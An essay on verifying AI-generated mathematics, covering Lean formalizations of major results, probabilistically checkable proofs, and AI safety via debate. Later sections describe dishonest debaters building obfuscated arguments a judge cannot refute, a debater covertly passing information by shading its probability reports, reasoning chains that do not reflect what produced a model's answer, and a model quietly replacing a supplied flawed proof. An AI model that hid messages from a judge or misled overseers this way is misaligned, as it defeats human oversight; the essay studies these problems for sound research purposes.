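Bastounis and colleagues also tested how such differences arise, using much smaller proofs. One theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factorization, so the code compiled even though the supplied proof was wrong. In another test, they supplied a correct proof, and the model returned a valid proof that left out the supplied proof's main step.

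Their explanation is convincing. A system that formalizes a proof typically writes code, runs Lean, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. This loop doesn't reward keeping the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

In the flawed proof about primes that leave remainder 1, a program could easily replace N with the one that works and prove the theorem. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the new proof might then conclude that the original nine lines were sound.

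Translating the Lean proof back into English would not solve the problem by itself, because someone would still have to check that the translation matches the code and that its reasoning matches the original manuscript.

Bastounis and colleagues support their warning with a proof that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether it has a faithful translation. Even a program that could solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, could not do this. Their example is a text that introduces "the least n" for which a certain equation has no solutions in whole numbers. If the equation is x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so no such least n exists and the text is meaningless. But in Lean, the usual function for the least element of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore accepts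 a translation in which n is 0, which hides the gap in the original.

This is a useful warning about definitions, but it does not explain what happened with Navier–Stokes. The differences in Lemma 8.6 and in the pressure bound came from different methods of proof, not from an ambiguity that no program could resolve. A theorem about all possible texts also does not rule out comparing one 166-page paper with its formalization, as Bastounis and colleagues did for two estimates. They used GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, which took about three minutes per estimate. They then had to check the mathematics themselves, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

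They state that they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and conclude that it needs the same peer review as any other. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

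That reply is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, since she can rely on the Lean proof and ignore the paper. But it concedes the point that matters to someone who wants to learn from the paper or reuse one of its lemmas. Kevin Buzzard said at the Royal Society in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

Mathematicians were already in a similar position with another problem. In August, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning roughly that one can describe it consistently with triples of complex numbers. Mathematicians had wanted to know this since 1947. His paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude, was hard to follow, and Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement. Kakaes quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid in *Transformation*, a weekly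 dispatch on mathematics and AI, as saying that the formalization was making people confident in the statement, but that work to connect it to Alpöge's proof had only just begun.

### A formal theorem that was a bit too weak

The main difficulty with Yang–Mills was the statement. Physicists base their account of electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces on Yang–Mills theory. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but mathematicians also want proof that the theory exists without simplifying approximations. Another Millennium Prize Problem asks for this, and for a proof that the theory has a mass gap, which implies that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced an existence proof by an unreleased model. According to Mint, the written proof has 1,147 pages and the Lean formalization has around a million lines.

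OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross. On 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in Lean were the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formalization agreed with the informal treatment. A week later they said they were satisfied and published the Lean code. They said of the written proof, "we do not claim to fully understand" it, and they did not yet release it.

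In a further statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues said that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, but that the hard part is determining whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to formulate stronger tests, which the submission passed.

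A formal existence theorem can be too weak if it asserts only that some quantum theory satisfies a list of general requirements. Physicists already know theories without interactions that satisfy such lists, so a program could prove the theorem by constructing one. Every step would be valid, as with the formal statement about primes whose "if" made it trivial. To exclude such cases, somebody has to know what distinguishes Yang–Mills theory from simpler theories and put that into the statement. The physicists could do this without following the 1,147 pages.

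Critics object that even the stronger result does not prove existence in the sense the prize problem requires. The official problem description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes what it calls weak existence, which one obtains by a compactness argument. In such an argument, one constructs approximate versions of the theory, shows that they all stay within certain bounds, and concludes that some sequence of them must have a limit. This shows little else about the limit, and another sequence might have a different one. The description accepts such an argument only if other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. The critics say that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind and establishes no comparable properties.

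Jaffe is also on the committee, so its members are unlikely to have overlooked the exclusion, but the committee's statement of 25 November does not mention it. Perhaps the committee thinks its stronger tests establish enough about the limit. If so, it would help to see the argument spelled out. Lean cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides could accept the same formal theorem and still disagree about whether it answers the prize question.

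There is some evidence for the result apart from Lean. The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that the programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles that would stop it, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. So an expert who had looked at the plan already expected it to work, which counts as evidence on the bolder reading of Poincaré. Witten also called the proof a very important milestone, though he thought it unlikely to change how physicists work.

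The committee's delay in releasing the written proof was controversial. On 25 November the committee defended the idea of a short check before publication but released all the remaining material from OpenAI, marking each item as unassessed. It also reported that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction relies on.

### Thirteen million lines and a one-line goal

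Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the proof in the 1990s, and in August 2026 a team of agents running on Anthropic's model Claude formalized it in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the formalization contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. One person reading a million lines in nearly six years would need about 74 years to read it all.

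The only line people wrote was the statement of the theorem. Lean's kernel and two outside programs, one of them comparator, checked the result, which relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommended putting the target theorem in its own file, as comparator requires, but warned that the target may be a bad translation of the intended theorem. For Fermat's Last Theorem that risk is very small, since the target involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, and any mathematician can read it.

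The short goal also means that most of the other definitions do not affect whether the theorem is true. The proof uses modular curves, Galois representations and many other objects with elaborate definitions. If the agents had defined one of these objects wrongly, the code would still contain a valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the conclusion does not mention that object. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, by contrast, the final statement depended on more than a thousand definitions.

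A wrong definition would still matter to anyone who wanted to reuse part of the proof. If the code has a theorem named after Barry Mazur, they need to know whether it is really Mazur's theorem, and they can't tell that from the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem at the top of the file.

Readers also could not assume they knew which arguments the agents had used. On the sixth day, after a remark by a human reviewer, one agent reread the statements in a finished part of the proof to work out which of Mazur's arguments it had followed. It concluded that the argument came from his 1977 paper on torsion points, not the 1978 one that the agent thought people usually cite. Anthropic published this passage without independently checking its mathematics.

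Before trying to prove a statement, the agents usually had other agents check that it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. The kernel would have rejected any proof of a false statement anyway, so these checks mainly saved effort.

Meta had much less success in May, when it claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one of the books and could not find a single accurate formalization, though Meta claimed to have formalized 56 per cent of the book's target statements. Every definition and theorem in a textbook is part of the goal, so no single correct statement can make up for mistakes in the others. Meta had used AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful, but those checks failed too.

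By autumn the better systems were fast as well as accurate. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that Anthropic could now do in 30 hours what had taken eleven days. The start-up Axiom Math announced a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem whose proof nobody had read in full. Independent experts told the magazine they were satisfied with Axiom's formalizations.

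Axiom says that it found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable. This is the best evidence so far for the group theorists' belief that the remaining errors were local. But the same caution applies as with Navier–Stokes, because a formal proof that bypasses a paper will not expose its errors. The theorem's statement also needs more care than Fermat's, since it has to define every family and every exception correctly.

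### A proof that people could take apart

Only about a third of the hundreds of results that OpenAI published in October came with formal proofs, so mathematicians have to check the rest by reading them. An OpenAI proof from May shows what such reading can achieve when the text is short enough and uses familiar ideas.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. With a suitably scaled square grid, the number grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every positive ε, the number is below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in a single attempt, and people then used the company's Codex tool to improve the exposition.

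*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, gives a simplified version of the proof. The complete argument runs from page 3 to page 7, and the mathematicians' individual comments on it take up most of the remaining pages.

The complex number (3 + 4i)/5 has absolute value 1, so adding it to a point on a grid with spacing 1/5 gives another grid point one unit away. Numbers of this kind explain why grids contain many unit distances. The model replaced the ordinary grid with points from larger and larger number systems. Each point then has f complex coordinates instead of one, and the proof uses numbers that have absolute value 1 in all f coordinates. Keeping only one coordinate of each point puts the arrangement back in the plane and preserves the unit distances.

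The counting is simple once these numbers are available. The arrangement has at most aᶠ points and at least ½·bᶠ unit distances, where a and b stay fixed as f grows and b is larger than a. The number of unit distances is therefore at least the number of points raised to a power close to log b/log a, which is greater than 1. The old grid is the case f = 1, and the new idea was to let f grow. Mathematicians already had number systems suitable for large f, from work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s, and knew similar methods for finding the special numbers.

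The model's reasoning text contains a motive for this idea. According to that text, the best arrangements can always have algebraic coordinates, though perhaps of enormous degree, and the enormous degree might be a source of counterexamples. It continues, "Number fields deserve a closer look". This passage makes the choice of construction in the unit-distance proof look much less arbitrary, as McKay's multiplication table did for his proof.

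The mathematicians could not say for certain why the model built its number systems using the prime 3, since the prime 2 makes the notation simpler. The model also used many primes at once to produce the special numbers, so it had to balance the number of primes against another growing quantity. After reading the proof, Will Sawin saw that a single prime is enough.

Understanding the proof also let people improve the result. The explicit exponent in the companion paper exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Later that month, Sawin raised the exponent to 1.014114 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), as Senger notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026).

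The unit-distance proof also has formal versions. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing research papers, reports one of 14,831 lines, and an independent one has roughly 33,000. Both assume two older results without proof. The developers of the shorter version checked the statements of those results by hand against the original papers. People had checked the unit-distance proof before the kernel did, so an error in the translation would do less damage than in the Navier–Stokes case.

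Mathematicians may manage something similar for Navier–Stokes, though the text is far longer. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (September 2026) draws mainly on two sections and three appendices of OpenAI's manuscript to construct the self-similar solutions, which keep the same shape as they shrink. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (November 2026) uses rapidly oscillating pulses to correct the remaining error. If specialists can check a complete version of this kind, they will have a written proof that does not depend on Lean's check of a different proof.

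## Checking a long argument at a few chosen places

Bastounis and colleagues needed to compare only two estimates to show that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper differs from its Lean code. If both had matched, the comparison would have revealed very little about the rest of the paper. A checker who hopes to skip most of a derivation faces the same problem, because she wants to conclude that nothing is wrong.

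### Random samples

Suppose a derivation has a million steps and one of them is wrong. A checker who picks 10,000 steps at random, and never misjudges a step, has a 1 per cent chance of finding the error. To have a 99 per cent chance, she has to check 990,000 steps.

Sampling works much better when errors are common. If 10,000 of the million steps are wrong, checking 459 random steps gives her a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one error. The same sample size would work for a billion steps if the same share were wrong. Finding no errors in a sample of that size is good evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the steps are wrong. But a derivation needs every step to be correct, and even an error rate of one in a thousand leaves almost no chance that 10,000 steps are all correct.

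A checker can do better than picking steps at random by choosing ones that look risky, such as the case of five neighbours in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. How much this helps depends on how well she can guess where the author went wrong.

### Proofs rewritten to spread errors

The writer can instead change the text so that checking a few random places is enough. In the early 1990s computer scientists proved that anyone with a complete formal proof can rewrite it as a probabilistically checkable proof, which a checker tests by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. If the claim has a proof of the stated length, the writer can produce a text that always passes. If it has none, every text fails with at least a set probability, such as one half, and the checker can repeat the test to make a mistake less likely.

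The rewriting uses a code that turns small differences into large ones. A simple code takes three bits, a, b and c, and lists the sum of every selection of those bits, writing 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd.

| Message | a | b | c | a+b | a+c | b+c | a+b+c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two messages differ only in c, but four of the seven entries differ, and the same is true of any two different messages. For longer messages, too, slightly more than half of the entries always differ.

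Suppose that a proof is a list of 1,000 bits, and that it is valid if it meets 5,000 conditions, each requiring some selection of the bits to have an even sum. One condition fails. A checker who tested a few conditions at random would probably miss it. Instead, she tosses a coin for each condition and adds together the sums for which the coin comes up heads. The total would be even if every condition held, but since one fails, it is odd whenever that condition's coin comes up heads, which is half the time. The total has the same parity as the sum of some selection of the 1,000 bits. The coded text has an entry for that selection, so she needs to read only that entry. After seven rounds, the chance that she has missed the failure is below 1 per cent.

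A dishonest writer could supply a table that doesn't encode any message. To catch this, the checker picks two selections of bits at random and confirms that their entries add up to the entry for the bits in exactly one of the two. A table that nearly always passes must be close to a genuine one. She can also work out the entry she needs from two randomly placed ones, so the writer cannot fool her by altering a few entries. Proof steps involve multiplication as well as addition, and a second table, of products, lets her check the multiplication.

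This version is impractical, since the table for 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ entries. The general theorem relies on more compact codes, and the best of them produce a text that is not enormously longer than the original proof. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that related cryptographic proofs are already in wide use. But somebody still has to write the complete formal proof first, and a checker who has that proof and a computer can usually run a kernel on every step. A human reader also learns little from checking the coded text. If the check fails, she doesn't learn which step was wrong, and if it passes, she learns only that a proof exists, which need not be the one in the author's manuscript.

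The method cannot catch mistakes in the reasoning of an ordinary written argument. Encoding the letters of a journal article would spread a misprint through the text, but a false line without misprints would pass. The code can spread mistakes in reasoning only if the rules of reasoning are exact enough for a computer to apply, and a journal article leaves many of its steps to a trained reader's judgement. Chen and colleagues explain that the classical results assume the computation has an exact mathematical definition, so they do not carry over when some steps consult a "black box" such as a human judge or the web.

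### Settling a dispute by halving

A checker can also let an opponent choose which steps to check. Suppose Anna and Ben both start with 1 and multiply by 3 eight times, keeping only the last two digits. Anna gets 61 and Ben gets 51.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 43 | 29 | 87 | 61 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 43 | 39 | 17 | 51 |

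A referee who has not seen these rows asks both for their number at step 4. Both answer 81, so their first disagreement must come later. They disagree at step 6 but agree on 43 at step 5. The referee does one multiplication, 43 × 3 = 129, and rules for Anna. Each question halves the stretch that could contain the first disagreement, so finding it in a computation of a million steps takes about 20 questions.

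*Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak referee with two competing parties, one of them honest, to work by Uriel Feige and others in the 1980s. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum later designed protocols for checking computations done on other people's machines, and one of these protocols is in commercial use. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a version for many parties, in which the referee repeats the search until all the remaining parties agree on the final state.

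Blockchains use the same method, with a program as the referee. *SafeComp* (2020) credits a system called TrueBit with the first such design. The referee does little work, but the parties may have to do more than the original computation, because they also prepare fingerprints of its intermediate states. In the *Dave* (2024) design, a party can also lose by running out of time, since otherwise a liar could avoid losing by not answering.

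The referee never checks the steps on which the parties agree, so halving offers no protection when both miss the same error. If Anna and Ben had both written 83 at step 4, the referee would have started from there and declared a winner whose answer was also wrong.

### Debate between AI systems

Halving requires two full versions of a computation, but a written derivation usually has only one version and a critic who doubts it. The critic can instead name the line they think is wrong. In the flawed proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4, the critic would point to line 6 and note that 3·7 = 21. The judge could confirm the mistake in seconds without reading anything else.

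Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how few bits such a judge has to read. One party writes down the output of every gate in a circuit, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs, which take about 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates. The result assumes that both parties have unlimited computing power, so the critic always finds the faulty gate if there is one.

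*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems in a similar way on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. In versions that break a claim into parts, one system defends an answer by dividing it into subclaims, the other contests one of these, and they continue until the disagreement is small enough for the human to settle.

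For example, one system might write a long program, and a critic might claim that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function through that input. The critic disputes a line of the trace that relies on a standard library, saying the library doesn't behave that way. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation is for a different version. The judge can look up which version is installed without understanding the program.

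Irving and his co-authors proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge with limited time can decide any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, but in practice the method depends on whether the honest debater can find the flaw. The only experiment in *AI safety via debate* was a basic one with images of handwritten digits, and the paper describes debate in natural language only as a proposal.

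### A flaw that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, though neither can say where. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

A small example is the claim that 91 is prime. Both debaters can tell that it is false without finding a factor, because 2⁹⁰ leaves remainder 64 on division by 91, and it would leave 1 if 91 were prime. The dishonest debater argues that 91 is prime because no number from 2 to 9 divides it. This would prove the claim if all eight subclaims were true, since every composite number below 100 has a factor in that range. She divides the subclaims into two groups, 2 to 5 and 6 to 9, and invites the critic to contest one. To reach the false subclaim, he has to choose 6 to 9, then 6 and 7, then 7. If he guesses each time, his chance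 of reaching it is one in eight.

Anyone can find the 7, but Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to be composite but that no one can factor in practice. With the same halving, the critic would have to choose the correct half about a thousand times in a row. If he could do that reliably, he could factor the number. Since he can't, he can only say that one of the subclaims must be false.

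A dishonest critic can say the same about a correct argument. In both cases, the critic insists that a long argument contains a mistake he can't locate, and almost any step the judge checks turns out to be right. Carlos Simpson was in the honest critic's position when he refuted Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem but could not point to the wrong step.

Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof of a primality test. They were more worried by their experiments, in which people debated physics questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The dishonest debaters could choose a related subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. They argued that the subclaim was true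 and that it supported their answer, then defended the subclaim in the same way. At the early branches of these arguments, nobody could tell which half contained the mistake.

Honest arguments in the same experiments were also long. Two already had around thirty subclaims with less than half written out. At the ends of the branches, the debaters might disagree only about whether a statement was nearly certain or 96 per cent likely. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to decide correctly, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

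They concluded that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if checking randomly chosen subclaims would be likely to expose a flaw. An argument meets this test if it is short, or if it can fail only when it contains many errors. When a critic cannot find the mistake, the judge can do little more than check subclaims at random.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

An early reply dropped the repeated splitting. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, but it has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce even if the AI's own reasoning was short.

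In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) returned to splitting but replaced the critic with an estimator, whose job is easier. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether his estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and at the end a person judges a single small claim. In each round before that judgment, the prover earns points if she correctly predicts how the estimator's new estimates will conflict with his previous one.

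With 91, the estimator can say that exactly one of the eight subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then denies that 91 is prime while giving each subclaim a 7/8 chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks a subclaim at random, says that his estimate is too low, and has the human judge it. She has a 7/8 chance of gaining 1/8 of a point and a 1/8 chance of losing 7/8, so on average she gains nothing. To profit, the dishonest prover now has to find a mistake in the estimates, and she can't do that without knowing that 7 is the factor. If she could work that out, the estimator could have too, because he has somewhat more computing power.

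Replacing 91 with 97, which is prime, reveals the weakness. The same eight subclaims are then all true, but a dishonest estimator can give the same estimates as before and deny that 97 is prime. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but wrong by only 1/8 about each subclaim, so the honest prover can gain only 1/8 of a point by exposing one of these errors. With a million subclaims, her gain would be negligible.

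Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest prover can find a stable way to split the claim. If every subclaim has at most an ε chance of being judged wrongly, the conclusion should have at most a ρ·ε chance of changing, for some small number ρ. The eight subclaims about 97 fail this test unless ρ is at least 8. If the prover has no stable way to split a true claim, the protocol rejects her argument, but a lack of stability does not make the protocol accept bad arguments.

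They also assume that the honest prover can answer every subclaim she uses. The computation needed to produce the estimates grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in a round, because the bound contains a factor of 2 raised to three times that number, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and only if the estimator's training keeps up with the prover's current strategy.

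The first version of the main theorem was itself wrong, because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three of the present six authors found the error and corrected it. (The acknowledgements thank Lean for refusing to accept Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.)

### Experiments and further objections

Several groups have tested simpler kinds of debate with language models. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) summarize the results as some evidence that debate helps certain limited AI judges. These experiments do not test the new protocol, and as of July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still treated its use in training language models as an open problem.

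Chen and colleagues doubt whether two AI systems will be equally able, and whether one of them will be truthful. With the obfuscated arguments, lying is easier than refuting the lie, so the usual reason for expecting a truthful system, that lying is harder, does not hold there.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a debate that ends in the right verdict may influence the judge in other ways. A debater usually has many correct arguments to choose from and can pick those that also promote something else. In their mathematical model of debate, one side reports a probability for each step and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. That side can send information about an unrelated matter by shading its reports slightly up or down. Each report reveals almost nothing, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so a long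 argument leaves more room for this tactic. The researchers suggest looking for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which would limit the tactic but give the judge more work.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol. Suppose an AI system says that most of the 99 studies of a drug found it effective, and lists 66 that did. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 entries are wrong, so a critic who picks one at random has a better than one in four chance of finding a false entry, even if he knows nothing about the drug. If the system had listed only 50 studies, a single wrong one could overturn the majority, and he would have to check them all. Under the protocol, the critic wins immediately if he can show that the conclusion is this sensitive to a single error. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with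 probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves on to that subclaim.

Suppose each of the 99 claims rests on 99 others in the same way, and each of those on 99 more, so that the argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom level. If the conclusion is false, one run of the protocol still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing it, because each of the three levels multiplies the chance by at least 1/4. With 293 runs, the chance is above 99 per cent. Nobody has to guess where the mistake is, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average.

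Chen and colleagues obtained a similar saving without an opponent. If the result stays the same when a small share ε of the human judgements is wrong, one of their protocols needs a number of judgements proportional to 1/ε, however many the full computation uses. They think this assumption is natural, because people make mistakes and several people can answer the same question. But asking ten people about line 6 only guards against mistakes in judging that line, and the derivation is still invalid if the line is false.

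These methods therefore save no work on a derivation. If one repeatedly splits a million steps in half, each claim depends on both of its parts, so the critic's chance of still following the part that contains a single error halves at every level. After 20 levels it is about one in a million, no better than picking a step at random.

Li and colleagues also proved that, whatever protocol she uses, a checker of this kind of derivation needs judgements on at least 98 per cent of the steps to be right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not the derivation contains an error. This holds even if an honest critic helps her, provided that neither of them can learn anything about a step except by asking for a judgement on it.

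A critic who understands the argument, though, can use his knowledge of what each line is for to choose which ones to test. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that a critic without that understanding can't compensate by choosing places more cleverly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might require Lean proofs of all mathematical subclaims and use debate for the vaguer ones, which rest on many pieces of evidence. This division seems sensible, but some of the judgements that people must still make when using Lean, such as whether every definition behind a theorem is right, are as delicate as a derivation.

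## Judging the reasoning chains of language models

Language models write far more reasoning than anyone will translate into Lean. A model usually writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning chain, before it answers, and another program, usually also a language model, can check this chain for mistakes. A step verifier judges the chain one step at a time, while a whole-solution verifier reads the complete solution and gives one verdict.

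Suppose the problem is to find the ages of three siblings, which are consecutive even numbers and add up to 30. A model writes this chain:

1. Let the ages be n, n + 1 and n + 2.
2. They add up to 30, so 3n + 3 = 30.
3. So n = 9.
4. The ages are 9, 10 and 11, which are consecutive even numbers.
5. Wait, 9 and 11 are odd. Consecutive even numbers differ by 2, so let the ages be n, n + 2 and n + 4.
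6. Then 3n + 6 = 30, so n = 8, and the ages are 8, 10 and 12.

The final answer is right. The model overlooks the word "even" in step 1 and ends step 4 with a false claim, but then abandons both errors. If it had stopped after step 4, its answer would have been wrong.

### How a chain differs from a derivation

Unlike the lines of a derivation, the steps of a chain usually don't cite what they use. A checker has to work out that step 6 takes the total of 30 from the problem and the names for the ages from step 5.

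A chain also contains abandoned attempts. Errors in steps 1 to 4 do not matter, because step 6 does not depend on them. Other false steps are deliberate. Line 1 of the proof about primes assumes something false in order to refute it, so a checker that marked it as a mistake would have misunderstood the proof.

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped this structure in 1,260 chains that five models wrote about competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics. They split the chains into about 248,000 steps and drew a dependency graph for each chain, labelling what each step does and how it relates to earlier ones, such as following from them or correcting them. On average, a step had fewer than two links to earlier steps, so individual steps need few premises, even in chains of several hundred steps.

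In the three models trained to reason at length, only 14.4 per cent of the wrong steps led to a wrong final answer. Another 6.0 per cent fed into a correct answer, and 79.6 per cent had no connection to the answer. These figures depend on the arrows being right, since a missing arrow makes an error look harmless. Language models drew nearly all of the arrows. The best model scored 0.65 against arrows that people had drawn independently, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.87 when people started from the model's arrows and corrected them.

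The models also checked their own work, mostly along the way. Lee and colleagues counted 19.1 local checks per chain, where a model questions a step it has just written, and 6.1 global checks, where it reviews a solution that already has an answer. Step 5 in the example is a global check, because step 4 had already given the ages. Earlier studies had found that most global checks simply restate the first answer, whether or not it is right. Local checks seem more useful. When one led to an explicit correction, the new step was correct 84 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the step it replaced. (So most of the steps that the models "corrected" had been right already, at least according to the language model that judged them.)

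A reasoning chain may also fail to show what produced the answer. In one of the models, the researchers hid individual steps and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for later steps. The results matched the dependencies marked by the arrows in the text barely better than a guess that each step depends on the nearest ones before it. A verifier can therefore find the written argument sound without establishing that the model relied on it.

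### Five ways to check a chain

| Method | What the checker reads | What it returns | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-solution verifier | The problem and the complete solution | One verdict, sometimes with the position of the first error | Overlooks one bad step in a long text |
| Step verifier | The problem, the steps so far and the current step | A verdict or score for each step | Accepts a plausible step whose fault shows only later |
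| Premise-augmented chain | Each step with only the steps it uses | A verdict for each step | Works from a wrong or incomplete list of premises |
| Condensed chain | A short version without the dead ends | The first wrong step in the short version | Never sees an error that the short version leaves out or repairs |
| Steps grouped by structure | Blocks of related steps, in order | A verdict for each block | Misses a bad step inside a plausible block |

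The first verifiers judged whole solutions to choose the best of several answers. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared models trained with feedback on each step to models trained with feedback only on their final answers. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues introduced PRM800K, a large collection of step-by-step judgements, which set the pattern for later step verifiers. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) credits Uesato's study with showing that feedback on steps makes reasoning more correct, and Lightman's with showing that it works better than feedback on outcomes alone.

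Such judgements are expensive to collect, so later developers often estimated them by having a model continue from a given step many times and counting how often it reached the right answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that this measures whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. For example, step 1 of the chain about ages is wrong, but it would get a high score if models usually detected that 9 is odd and started again.

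Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues proposed premise-augmented chains in 2025. A model first works out which earlier steps each step uses, and the verifier then judges the step from those alone, much as Lamport wanted readers to do with structured proofs. To check step 3, the verifier needs only the equation in step 2. It therefore has little to read for each step, however long the chain is, but its verdict depends on the list of premises being complete. If the list for step 1 contains only the premise that the ages are consecutive numbers, the verifier will pass step 1.

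In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) shorten the chain before they check it. One language model rewrites it as a direct solution, without the failed attempts and repeated calculations, and a second, the verifier, looks for the first wrong step in that solution. On the ages problem, the short version would contain little more than steps 5 and 6, which is what someone who cares about the final argument would want to check. Experts also found the short versions easier to judge, and the verifier was trained on their judgements of about 40,000 solutions.

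Wu and colleagues call the short version a faithful proxy for the original reasoning. This assumption is the method's weak point, because a model that rewrites a flawed argument may correct it in the process, as GPT-6 Astra did when it turned a wrong factorization into a valid Lean proof. The verifier's test set, OPV-Bench, also consists of short versions, so a high score on it doesn't show that the rewriting preserves errors in the original chains.

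Jiwei Fang and colleagues' Graph of Verification groups related steps into blocks whose size depends on the structure of the argument. For example, two consecutive steps that together solve an equation might form one block, much as a mathematician treats several lines as one thought. Grouping steps reduces the number of separate judgements and gives each one more context.

### Finding the first wrong step

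ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in solutions to problems that range from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier names exactly the right step and the share of correct solutions that it passes. This mean is low if either share is low, so a verifier that passes everything scores zero.

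*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reports a score of 75.8 for its best step verifier, 1.5 points above the next-best specialized step verifier in the comparison. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 87.9. The comparison includes no newer commercial models on this test, and they might well score higher still.

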